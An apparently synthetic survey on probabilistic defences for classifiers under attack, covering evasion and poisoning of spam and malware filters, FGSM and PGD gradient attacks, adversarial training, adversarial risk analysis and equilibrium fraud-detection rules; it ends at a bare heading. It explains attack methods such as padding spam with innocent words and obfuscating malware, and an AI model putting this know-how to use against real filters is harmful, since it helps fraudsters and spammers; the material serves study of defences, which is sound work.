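# Bayesian and Probabilistic Defences for Classifiers Under Attack: What They Guarantee

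## Attacks on classifiers and two ways to measure security

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed set. For example, a spam filter labels each email "spam" or "legitimate", and a digit recogniser labels each image with a numeral from 0 to 9. Modern classifiers learn from examples that come with correct labels. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output mostly matches those labels. For a new input, the trained classifier computes a probability for each label and normally returns the most probable one.

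All of this relies on new inputs resembling the training data. In security they often don't, because somebody gains from a wrong answer and can change the input to get one. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction is more likely to be detected and switch to several smaller ones.

Bayesian and probabilistic defences assign probabilities to whatever the defender doesn't know: what the attacker will do, what the input looked like before tampering, or which parameters are right. The defender then picks the label with the lowest expected loss. The more common standard of security is stricter and requires that no permitted alteration change the label. A classifier can do well on expected loss and badly on this standard, or the reverse, so it matters a great deal which one a claim of security refers to.

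### Evasion and poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of these attacks, AI 100-2. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates evasion from poisoning. In evasion, the attacker alters inputs to a trained classifier. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training, usually by inserting or modifying training examples.

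A spammer can use words that are common in ordinary mail for either evasion or poisoning. To evade the filter, the spammer adds them to a message sent today, which makes it look legitimate, so the filter lets it through. To poison the filter, the spammer adds them in bulk to spam that it will later train on. The filter then learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Researchers designed this poisoning attack against Bayesian spam filters in 2008.

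Rios Insua and colleagues tested an evasion attack on a standard spam dataset, letting the spammer add one "good" word to each spam message. The accuracy of a naive Bayes filter, a simple probabilistic classifier, fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%, though the 50% figure varied widely across the 100 random splits of the data. The false-alarm rate did not change, because the spammer does not alter legitimate messages.

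The clean input x is the input before any tampering, and the observed input x' is what the classifier receives. If nobody has tampered, x' = x. The defender sees only x'.

### Threat models

A claim that a classifier is secure means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals: making a system unusable (an availability breakdown), making it give wrong answers that suit the attacker (an integrity violation) and extracting private information from it (a privacy compromise). Evasion is an integrity violation, and the attacker often wants errors in only one direction. A spammer, for example, wants spam to pass as legitimate but has no use for legitimate email being marked as spam.

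Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its parameters and its defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Rios Insua and colleagues object that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge in practice, except perhaps insiders. Some field evidence supports them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of them seems to have used an optimisation method.

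Still, keeping a model secret gives weak protection. Black-box attacks on image classifiers now typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and use the result against the real target. The phishing attackers may not have needed anything better. White-box analysis remains the normal test of a defence because it shows what happens once an attacker knows how the system works.

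The attacker's permitted changes are usually defined by a distance between inputs and a perturbation radius, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel (the "max norm", or $\ell_\infty$). For other data, it can be the number of features changed. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) described program files by 76 yes/no features and let the attacker alter at most four. A regression classifier that sorted unaltered files into four categories with 69% accuracy dropped to 53% when the attacker changed one feature and to 42% with four.

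A radius is only a proxy for the real limits on an attacker. A malicious program must still run after it is changed, and a spam message must still sell something. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods from image research, applied directly to network traffic or program files, produce alterations that no attacker could carry out. A radius can also exclude changes that an attacker could make, since a spammer can rewrite a whole message, however far that moves it by some mathematical distance.

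### FGSM and PGD

Within a threat model, the attacker still has to find a damaging change. An attacker who knows the parameters θ can use calculus to find one. Training minimises a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker can hold θ fixed and compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel of the input.

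The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, to explain why such tiny changes do harm. If there are n features and the weights have average size m, shifting each feature by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by εmn. With 10,000 features, an average weight size of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the score rises by 10. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply.

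With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. On colour photographs, altering each pixel by 0.007, which is invisible to a person, was enough to change a large network's classification.

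Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times, with a smaller step size α, and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here S is the set of permitted changes, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest permitted point whenever a step goes outside the limits. Attackers usually run the attack from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

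To test how close PGD comes to the worst permitted change, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, which PGD would not find.

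That concession means that an error rate under PGD is only a lower bound on the error rate under the worst permitted attack. A successful attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable, but a classifier that withstands PGD may still fail under another attack. The gap between the two error rates can be huge, particularly if a defence spoils the gradients that PGD follows. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers have repeatedly published defences after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them. In one study alone, researchers circumvented 13 defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence in place.

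### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. In ordinary training, the algorithm looks for parameters with a low average loss on clean inputs. In adversarial training, it looks for parameters with a low average loss after an attacker has done the most damaging permitted thing to each input. Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

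where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. In practice the algorithm alternates. It runs PGD on a batch of training inputs, adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered batch, and repeats with fresh attacks on the new parameters.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a crude version of adversarial training, with an equal mix of clean and FGSM-altered digits, and cut the error rate on FGSM attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD in the inner loop and kept accuracy above 89% on MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried. Accuracy was 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

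If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network on the inputs concerned. This guarantee requires no assumptions about what attackers want. But PGD only approximates the maximum, and the training data are only a sample of the inputs the network will face. In practice, adversarial training therefore provides strong evidence that the network resists attacks, but not proof.

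### Prior, posterior and choice by expected utility

Standard training ends with a single value of θ. A Bayesian instead keeps a probability distribution over all values. It begins with a prior p(θ), the probabilities before any data. After the training data D arrive, Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

$$p(\theta\mid D) \propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta),$$

so that parameter values gain probability in proportion to how well they predicted the data. To classify a new input, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

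$$p(y\mid x, D) = \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) averages the predictions of a neural network over plausible parameter values. When those values lead to different labels for an input, the average spreads probability over several labels, which shows that the prediction is uncertain.

To choose an answer, the defender needs both probabilities and a utility u(a, y), the value of answering a when the truth is y. The defender then picks the answer with the highest expected utility, $\sum_y u(a,y)\,p(y\mid x,D)$. If every correct answer is worth 1 and every error 0, this is the most probable label, as Gallego and colleagues note. Other utilities can favour a less probable label. Suppose a message is spam with probability 0.8, and blocking a legitimate email is ten times as bad as delivering spam. If delivering spam counts as a loss of 1, blocking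 the message has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and delivering it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the filter should deliver the message even though it is probably spam.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for neural networks, because it has no closed-form solution, it runs over millions of parameters or more, and the posterior has many separate peaks. Most work uses one of two families of approximation instead.

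Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior and averages their predictions. Roughly, it treats the current parameter setting as a particle, gives it a random push, and simulates its slide across a landscape defined by the posterior. The point where the particle stops becomes the next sample if it passes an accept-or-reject test, which corrects for errors in the simulation. With enough samples the average converges to the true answer, but drawing them takes a lot of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 specialised processors for a network of only 20 layers, and a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), such sampling methods are still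 used mainly for small models and as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

Variational inference uses optimisation to approximate the posterior. It takes a simple family of distributions, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the centres and widths to match the posterior as closely as possible. The method works with ordinary training tools, though *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that it roughly doubles the number of quantities to learn. A bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot capture the many peaks of the true posterior. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that this whole class of methods never recovers the true posterior, so the stated confidence can be wrong even with unlimited data.

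Izmailov and colleagues found that approximations that take little compute gave different predictive distributions from HMC. Deep ensembles, which are several networks trained separately from different starting points, came closer to HMC than standard variational inference did. So the "Bayesian neural networks" tested in two papers may be rather different, and a theorem about the exact posterior need not hold for either.

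### Worst-case risk and expected risk

Let f be a classifier, and let $A_\varepsilon(x)$ be the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. The worst-case risk is the error rate when every input suffers the most damaging permitted alteration:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary error rate.

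For the alternative, the defender needs an attacker model p(x'|x), a probability distribution over what the attacker will turn x into. (The similar phrase "attack model" in Mądry and colleagues means the set of permitted changes, with no probabilities attached.) The expected risk under an attacker model is

$$R_{\text{exp}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\int \mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\;p(x'\mid x)\,dx'\Big]$$

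The formulas differ only in that one takes a maximum and the other an average. When attackers alter only some kinds of input, as spammers do, the distribution also depends on the label and becomes p(x'|x, y). The defender can guess p, fit it to past attacks, or use adversarial risk analysis, which derives p by simulating the attacker's decision problem and treating the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain.

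If the attacker model gives probability only to changes within the radius, expected risk can't exceed worst-case risk, because an average can't exceed a maximum. A low worst-case risk therefore protects against every attacker model confined to that set, including ones the defender never considered. A low expected risk doesn't guarantee a low worst-case risk. If exactly one of an input's 1,000 permitted alterations fools the classifier, the worst-case loss is 1, but the expected loss is 0.001 under an attacker model that treats all the alterations as equally likely. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the attacker can find the alteration that works, and PGD is designed to search for it.

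A deeper reason for the gap is that the worst alteration depends on f, so it changes when the defender changes the classifier, unlike an attacker model fixed in advance. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, contrast their worst-case analysis with earlier work on random or prescribed attacks, which don't depend on the fitted classifier. For two categories, they show that worst-case risk includes an extra term tied to the probability that a clean input lies within the radius of a point the classifier assigns to the other category. This term can be large even for a classifier with few errors, if many inputs lie close to its boundary.

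Expected risk also has advantages over worst-case risk. Worst-case risk counts alterations that no real attacker would bother with, and guarding against all of them may reduce accuracy on clean inputs. It also ignores alterations beyond the chosen radius, whereas an attacker model can give them as much probability as the evidence warrants. If the attacker model is good, expected risk is the quantity the defender cares about. But it is hard to know whether the model is good, because the attacker has every reason to make it wrong.

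### What to ask of a claimed guarantee

Papers on defences use words like "robust" and "guaranteed" for quite different results. These questions separate them:

- Which attacks does it cover? The answer should name a distance and a radius, or else an attacker model, and say whether the attacker knows the defence. A bound on changes to individual pixels implies nothing about, say, a rotated image, and a defence against evasion may do nothing against poisoning.

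- Which inputs? A certificate, meaning a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the verdict, usually concerns one input at a time. A risk is an average over inputs. If the worst-case risk is 5%, one input in twenty remains open to attack, and a spammer who is free to choose what to send can send only messages of that sort.

- Which parameters? For a BNN the claim might concern one network drawn from the posterior, most such networks, or the averaged prediction. If 95% of the sampled networks resist every permitted change to an input, it doesn't automatically follow that their average does, since a few very confident networks can sway an average.

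- Does it say "all" or "most"? "Most" needs a probability distribution behind it, and it matters a lot whether that distribution describes random noise, the posterior, or the defender's beliefs about the attacker. An attacker doesn't draw alterations at random, so a claim about 99.9% of random perturbations is compatible with a successful attack on every single input.

- What does it assume? Common assumptions are clean training data, exact inference, an accurate attacker model, and an inner maximisation that really found the maximum. Gallego and colleagues, for example, assume untainted training data and use it to estimate what clean inputs look like. An attacker who can poison that data undermines the defence before the first altered input arrives.

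## Modelling an attacker whose aims and knowledge are uncertain

To average over attacks, a defender needs a probability for each one. Records of past attacks are of limited use, because attackers change their methods once a filter starts to catch them. The defender can instead work out what an attacker would want to do. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) used game theory to do this for spam. Its game relies on a strong assumption about what each side knows about the other, and adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is an attempt to avoid that assumption.

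### The 2004 spam game

In the game, the defender chooses a classifier and the spammer chooses how to alter spam. The defender gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, above all from blocking legitimate mail. The spammer gains whenever spam gets through but loses something with every alteration, since a message stripped of its sales talk no longer sells anything. A spammer therefore leaves a message alone if disguising it would lose more than delivery would gain. This limits how far spam is altered, as a perturbation radius would, but the limit comes from the spammer's incentives.

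Game theorists usually solve such games by finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. Dalvi and colleagues thought this impractical here. With n yes/no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ possible classifiers, far too many to search. An equilibrium also presumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they considered "highly unrealistic". They had the two sides move in turn instead:

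1. The defender trains a naive Bayes filter on clean data, as if there were no attacker.
2. The spammer, who knows the filter exactly, finds the cheapest set of changes that gets each blocked message through, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth.
3. The defender, who knows the spammer's costs and gains exactly, works out what the spammer will do to every message and adjusts the filter.

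For the third step, let A(x) be the message that the spammer turns x into. The probability that a spam message arrives as x' is then the total probability of all the clean spam messages that end up there:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

The defender uses this probability in Bayes' rule instead of the one learned from clean spam. The probability for legitimate mail stays the same because the spammer doesn't alter that mail.

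Dalvi and colleagues tried this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 of them legitimate and 481 spam. The plain filter missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Against a spammer who replaced words with synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 and the adjusted one 164.

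These are big improvements, but the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the defender had calculated. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for more rounds, it never settled. The spammer padded messages with the most innocent-looking words, so those words looked suspicious after retraining and the spammer dropped them. Once spam no longer contained them, they looked innocent again after the next retraining, and the spammer went back to them. The defender's average payoff alternated between two values.

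### The objection to common knowledge

The second and third steps work only if each side knows the other's costs, gains and probabilities. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this common-knowledge assumption was unlikely to hold in practice, but argued that each side could probably make a rough guess at these values.

In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) reply that the assumption is unrealistic in security. Rios Insua and colleagues explain that adversaries try to conceal information. A spammer, for example, doesn't publish the profit on each message. A rough guess can also do harm in the third step, which gives every alteration a probability of either 0 or 1, because a defender who gets the spammer's costs slightly wrong may assign probability 0 to the alteration the spammer makes.

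Even if the attacker has full knowledge, as in a white-box attack, the defender moves first and so still has to know the attacker's preferences. Rios Insua and colleagues point out that an attacker who can inspect the classifier doesn't need to know the defender's preferences.

John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s gave game theory a way to handle private information. In a Bayesian game, each player has a "type" that fixes the player's aims and beliefs. Only that player knows the type, but the others know how probable each type is. All players must start from the same probabilities and know that they do. Rios Insua and colleagues find this assumption, called a common prior, just as unrealistic for security.

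Ordinary risk analysis avoids the problem by leaving out the opponent's reasoning. It multiplies the probability of a harmful event by the harm it would do. According to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), this fails when an intelligent adversary watches the defender, because the probability of an attack then depends on the defence. Researchers proposed adversarial risk analysis (ARA) in 2009 to fix the shortcomings of both game theory and ordinary risk analysis, according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019). ARA models a strategic opponent, as game theory does, but advises only one side and doesn't require that side to know what the other wants.

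### Adversarial risk analysis step by step

The defender wants the probability that an observed message x' is spam. If spammers alter only spam, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{spam}\mid x')\;\propto\;p(\text{spam})\sum_{x}p(x'\mid x,\text{spam})\,p(x\mid\text{spam})$$

$$p(\text{legitimate}\mid x')\;\propto\;p(\text{legitimate})\,p(x'\mid\text{legitimate})$$

where the sum runs over every clean message that could have become x'. Clean training data supply everything except p(x'|x, spam), the attacker model. ARA builds it in four steps.

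**Write down the attacker's problem.** For a given spam message x, the attacker considers each possible alteration a, including doing nothing. Let $q_a$ be the attacker's own probability that the altered message gets through. The expected utility of a is

$$q_a\,u_A(\text{delivered},a)+(1-q_a)\,u_A(\text{blocked},a),$$

and the attacker picks the alteration with the highest value. The utilities $u_A$ include the cost of making the change.

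The defender knows neither $u_A$ nor $q_a$, so it gives each a probability distribution. Naveiro and colleagues use gamma distributions for the attacker's gains and losses, because a person can set one from a best guess and an estimate of how far off it may be. They use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for the attacker's belief about the verdict.

A computer draws one set of utilities and beliefs from these distributions, finds the best alteration for an attacker who has them, and repeats this K times.

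**Count the results.** The estimate of p(x'|x, spam) is the share of the K simulated attackers who turned x into x'.

The defender puts these shares into the sum above and picks the label with the highest expected utility. As K grows, the shares converge on the probabilities that the defender's assumptions imply. Those probabilities may differ from what real spammers do, and taking more draws won't correct the difference.

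Dalvi's game is a special case of this procedure. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) shows that if the defender is certain about the attacker's utilities and beliefs, every draw produces the same alteration, so each probability becomes 0 or 1 and the calculation reduces to the formula in the third step.

### A worked example

Suppose that half of all messages are spam and that a suspicious word appears in 90% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. A message arrives without the word. A defender who ignores attackers computes

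$$p(\text{spam}\mid\text{no word})=\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.9}=0.1$$

and delivers it.

Now suppose that spammers can delete the word. Deletion weakens the sales pitch, at a cost of 0.36. The spammer expects a message with the word to fail for certain, and a message without it to get through with probability 0.9. The defender doesn't know what delivery is worth to the spammer, and treats the benefit b as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Deleting the word pays if

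$$0.9\,b>0.36,\quad\text{that is, if } b>0.4.$$

In the attacker model, a uniform draw between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.6, so about 600 of 1,000 simulated spammers would delete the word.

Spam can now arrive without the word in two ways. In 10% of cases the word was never there, and in another 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% the spammer took it out. The probability of no word, given spam, rises from 0.1 to 0.64, and

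$$p(\text{spam}\mid\text{no word})=\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.9}=\frac{0.64}{1.54}\approx 0.42.$$

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the defender still delivers the message. The decision changes only if 0.1 + 0.9d exceeds 0.9, where d is the deletion probability, so d must be above 8/9, or about 0.89. With these beliefs and benefits, that requires a deletion cost below 0.1.

| Deletion probability | Chance of spam, word absent | Chance of spam, word present |
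|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 78% |
| 0.89 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 0% |

The new probability can change the decision even when the most likely label stays the same. If delivering spam is twice as bad as blocking legitimate mail, the expected loss is 2 × 0.42 = 0.84 for delivering the message and 0.58 for blocking it, so the defender should block it. A defender who ignores attackers would still deliver it, because they would calculate an expected loss of 0.2 for delivering and 0.9 for blocking.

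The defender can handle uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs in the same way. Suppose the defender thinks the spammer is equally likely to expect a success chance of 0.9 or 0.45. If the spammer expects 0.45, deletion is worthwhile only if b exceeds 0.8, which has probability 0.2. The overall deletion probability then drops to 0.4, and the chance that the message is spam to 34%.

A simple filter blocks messages with the word and delivers the rest. When 60% of spammers delete the word, the filter misses 64% of spam and blocks 10% of legitimate mail, for an error rate of 37%. If every spammer deletes it, the filter misses all spam and the error rate rises to 55%, which is worse than blocking everything. A defender should therefore keep using the word if they trust the attacker model, but ignore it if they go by the worst case.

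### The regress

The 0.9 in the example was an assumption, and it is the hardest number to justify. A spammer's belief about what gets through depends on how the filter works, which in turn depends on what the defender expects spammers to do. To set a distribution for $q_a$, the defender has to consider what the attacker thinks the defender expects the attacker to do, and this reasoning has no natural end.

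Economists describe the depth of such reasoning as level-k thinking. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, and a player at each higher level assumes the opponent is one level below. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) applies this idea to bidding. A level-2 bidder assumes that the rival is at level 1 and therefore assumes the bidder is at level 0.

Whether the depth of reasoning matters depends on the problem. In the worked example, it makes no difference when both errors are equally bad. A defender who expects a deletion rate of 0.6 ends up with the same filter as one who expects no deletions, so a spammer who reasons further has nothing new to respond to.

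If the cost of deletion falls to 0.05, about 94% of spammers delete the word. That is above the threshold of 0.89, so the defender's best response is to reverse the filter, because messages without the word are now probably spam and messages with it are probably legitimate. But a spammer who expects the reversed filter leaves the word in, and a defender who expects that should return to the original filter. How a message is classified therefore depends on whether the defender stops at an odd or an even step of this reasoning. The repeated game studied by Dalvi and colleagues oscillated in much the same way.

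In practice, people stop the regress in several ways. The most direct is to pick a level that fits how sophisticated the opponent seems. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) favours continuing until the defender has no more information, then using a non-informative distribution, which treats no answer as more likely than another. In the worked example, this could mean treating every deletion rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average rate is then 0.5, and the message without the word has a 38% chance of being spam. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018), which deals with agents that learn by trial and error against an opponent, suggests adding more randomness at higher levels because the defender knows less about each one.

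Naveiro and colleagues model very little of the attacker's reasoning about the defender. They represent the attacker's belief with a beta distribution centred on the defender's own probability that the altered message is spam. To calculate that probability, they add up the probabilities of all the spam messages that could have been altered to produce the message and compare the total with the probability of a legitimate one. The spread of the distribution represents everything they don't know about the attacker's reasoning.

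*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a study of route planning against an opponent, mentions an alternative called mirror equilibrium for opponents who lack perfect knowledge and must learn. The defender assumes that the opponent is analysing the defender in the same way, and looks for beliefs on both sides that are consistent with each other. This removes the arbitrary stopping point but brings back some of the symmetry between the players that ARA was designed to avoid.

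A defender cannot use any of these methods to find out how deeply a particular spammer reasons, so it is sensible to compute the verdict at several depths. If the verdict keeps changing, as it does when deletion is easy, the attacker model does not really settle it.

### Tests on spam and malware

Naveiro and colleagues built the first ARA classifier, ACRA, on top of naive Bayes. Their test data held 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and described each by the presence or absence of 54 words. The simulated spammer made the one-word additions that had cut the accuracy of plain naive Bayes from 88.6% to 76.1%. ACRA reached 91.9% on the attacked mail and missed 17.7% of the spam, compared with 50% for the plain filter. It also raised fewer false alarms, 1.9% against about 6.8%. (The paper prints 68% for the plain filter, but only 6.8% fits the accuracies it reports.)

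So ACRA did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on clean mail, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. The last column of the table above shows how this can happen. The more often spammers disguise their messages, the less likely a spam-like message is to be spam. In the experiment the spammer lost little by adding a word, so the defender expected almost no spam to arrive unaltered, and a message that looked like ordinary spam was more likely to be a legitimate one with unlucky wording. Dalvi and colleagues had noticed the same effect. It helps the defender only while spammers keep altering nearly all their messages. A spammer who sends the old messages unchanged benefits, because the filter is more likely to let them through.

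When the attacker added two words to spam messages, plain naive Bayes missed all the spam in two of the three datasets that Naveiro and colleagues tested. ACRA missed 5.7% of the spam in one of those two datasets and 30.5% in the other.

The conditions favoured the defender, though, because the simulated spammer's costs and gains sat exactly at the centre of the defender's narrow distributions. The defender put the spammer's gain at 5 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so there was almost no uncertainty about aims. Most of the uncertainty concerned the spammer's beliefs, and accuracy fell as Naveiro and colleagues widened it.

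They also compared ACRA with a common-knowledge version that fixed the spammer's belief at a single value. The two performed about equally well when the spammer held that belief. When the spammer's beliefs were shifted at random, ACRA performed better and stayed above 87% accuracy throughout. This supports the case against assuming common knowledge, at least for errors about that one quantity.

Computation limits the method too. For every incoming message, ACRA has to simulate attackers for each clean message it might have been made from. If spammers can change any of the 54 words, there are $2^{54}$ candidates. Naveiro and colleagues reduced this number by allowing only one or two added words and by sampling among the candidates. Sampling half of them lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and sampling a tenth lowered it by almost eight.

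The malware study, *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Redondo and Ríos Insua, 2019), tested the method against a real attack tool called metame. This open-source program rewrites the code of other programs without changing what they do, for example by replacing some instructions with others that have the same effect. Naive Bayes classified unaltered recent programs as malicious or benign with 86% accuracy. Obfuscating the malicious ones lowered its accuracy by about 31%.

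Redondo and Ríos Insua drastically simplified the attacker's aims. Their attacker gets a utility of 1 if the malware passes and 0 if it doesn't, with no penalty for changing the malware, so only the attacker's belief remains uncertain. (*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* makes the same simplification.) Their ARA classifier was more accurate on obfuscated malware than the best version of naive Bayes. It also did better when they penalised missed malware more heavily than false alarms.

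The size of the gain is hard to judge because the results appear only in graphs. They are also the best results from a large number of parameter settings, with no mention of separate data for choosing among them, so they may overstate the method's performance. However, the attacker didn't match the model, which assumes someone who only adds features and picks the change most likely to fool the classifier. Metame applies its replacements mechanically, without using any information about the classifier, and can remove features as well as add them. This makes the improvement somewhat more encouraging than one against a simulated attacker that follows the defender's own model.

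### The game theorists' reply

In the worked example, no fixed filter was stable when the deletion cost was low, but a filter that makes some decisions at random can be. Suppose the defender randomizes so that deleting the word raises a message's chance of delivery by 0.45, and the spammer knows this. With a deletion cost of 0.05, deletion is worthwhile only if the spammer's benefit from delivery exceeds 0.05/0.45 = 1/9, which has probability 8/9. At exactly that deletion rate, the word gives the defender no information, so the defender has no reason to change the filter, and the spammer has no reason to change either. This is an equilibrium even though the defender doesn't know the spammer's benefit.

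*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) develops this kind of answer in general. It uses a Harsanyi-style Bayesian game in which the attacker belongs to one of m types, and the defender knows only the probability $p_i$ of each type i. An attacker of type i who sends the input v gains $b_i(v)$ if it goes undetected and loses $c_i(v)$ if the defender detects it. The defender loses what the attacker gains, and false alarms add to the defender's loss. Attackers can send any input instead of having to alter a clean one, so there is no perturbation radius.

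An attacker cares only about π(v), the probability that the defender flags v. The expected gain from sending v is

$$(1-\pi(v))\,b_i(v)-\pi(v)\,c_i(v).$$

If the defender wants to hold type i to a gain of at most $G_i$, whatever v that attacker chooses, then rearranging gives the lowest detection probability that will do it. To hold every type to its limit, the defender takes the largest of these values, or zero if they are all negative:

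$$\pi_G(v)=\max\left\{0,\;\max_i\frac{b_i(v)-G_i}{b_i(v)+c_i(v)}\right\}$$

Roussillon and Loiseau prove that some defence of this form is always optimal. The defender therefore has to find only m numbers, one limit for each type of attacker, however many possible inputs there are. To apply the rule, the defender draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 and flags v if $\pi_G(v)$ reaches it.

Suppose a card fraudster gains the transaction amount, A, if the transaction goes through and nothing otherwise. The rule then flags amounts above G with probability 1 − G/A, where G is the fraudster's maximum expected gain. If G is €70, the bank flags a €700 transaction with probability 0.9 and a €140 transaction with probability 0.5, and the fraudster expects to gain €70 from either. Roussillon and Loiseau fitted this rule to 284,807 real card transactions. The bank flagged €700 transactions about 90%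 of the time when a false alarm cost it 0.6% of the amount, but only about 10% of the time when a false alarm cost 7.4%. They replaced the real frauds in the data with ideal attackers of a single type, so the results illustrate the shape of the rule but don't test how well it handles unknown aims.

The equilibrium defence gives a stronger guarantee than anything ARA offers. It maximises the defender's minimum average payoff, so the defender can count on at least that average whatever the attackers send, however deeply they reason and however poorly they understand the filter. Common knowledge is needed to argue that attackers will play their equilibrium strategies, but the guarantee holds even if they don't. An ARA classifier has no guaranteed minimum, because its expected loss is correct only if real attackers behave as the simulated ones do.

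A defender who has good reason to think that spammers are lazy, or wrong about the filter, can use that belief in ARA. The equilibrium defence leaves it out and is therefore more cautious, producing extra false alarms to guard against attacks that may never happen.

The equilibrium approach also requires knowledge about the attacker. In the basic game, both sides know the probability of each attacker type, the share of inputs that are attacks, and the distribution of legitimate inputs. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender can do without all three, given enough labelled past examples, and that the probability of learning a suboptimal defence shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. This answers much of the complaint about common priors. But the defender still needs a list of attacker types and what each type gains from every input, and the labels must record which type was behind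 each attack. ARA similarly requires a distribution over the attacker's utilities. Both approaches therefore need the defender to put probabilities on what attackers want, but they handle attackers' beliefs differently. ARA tries to estimate those beliefs, while the equilibrium defence guards against all possible beliefs.

The floor is also an average over attacker types, so a defender can meet it while doing very badly against a rare type. It applies only to payoff, and so falls far short of the worst-case standard for verdicts. The bank that flags €700 transactions nine times in ten, for example, lets through one in ten frauds of that amount by design.

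## Inferring the original input at prediction time

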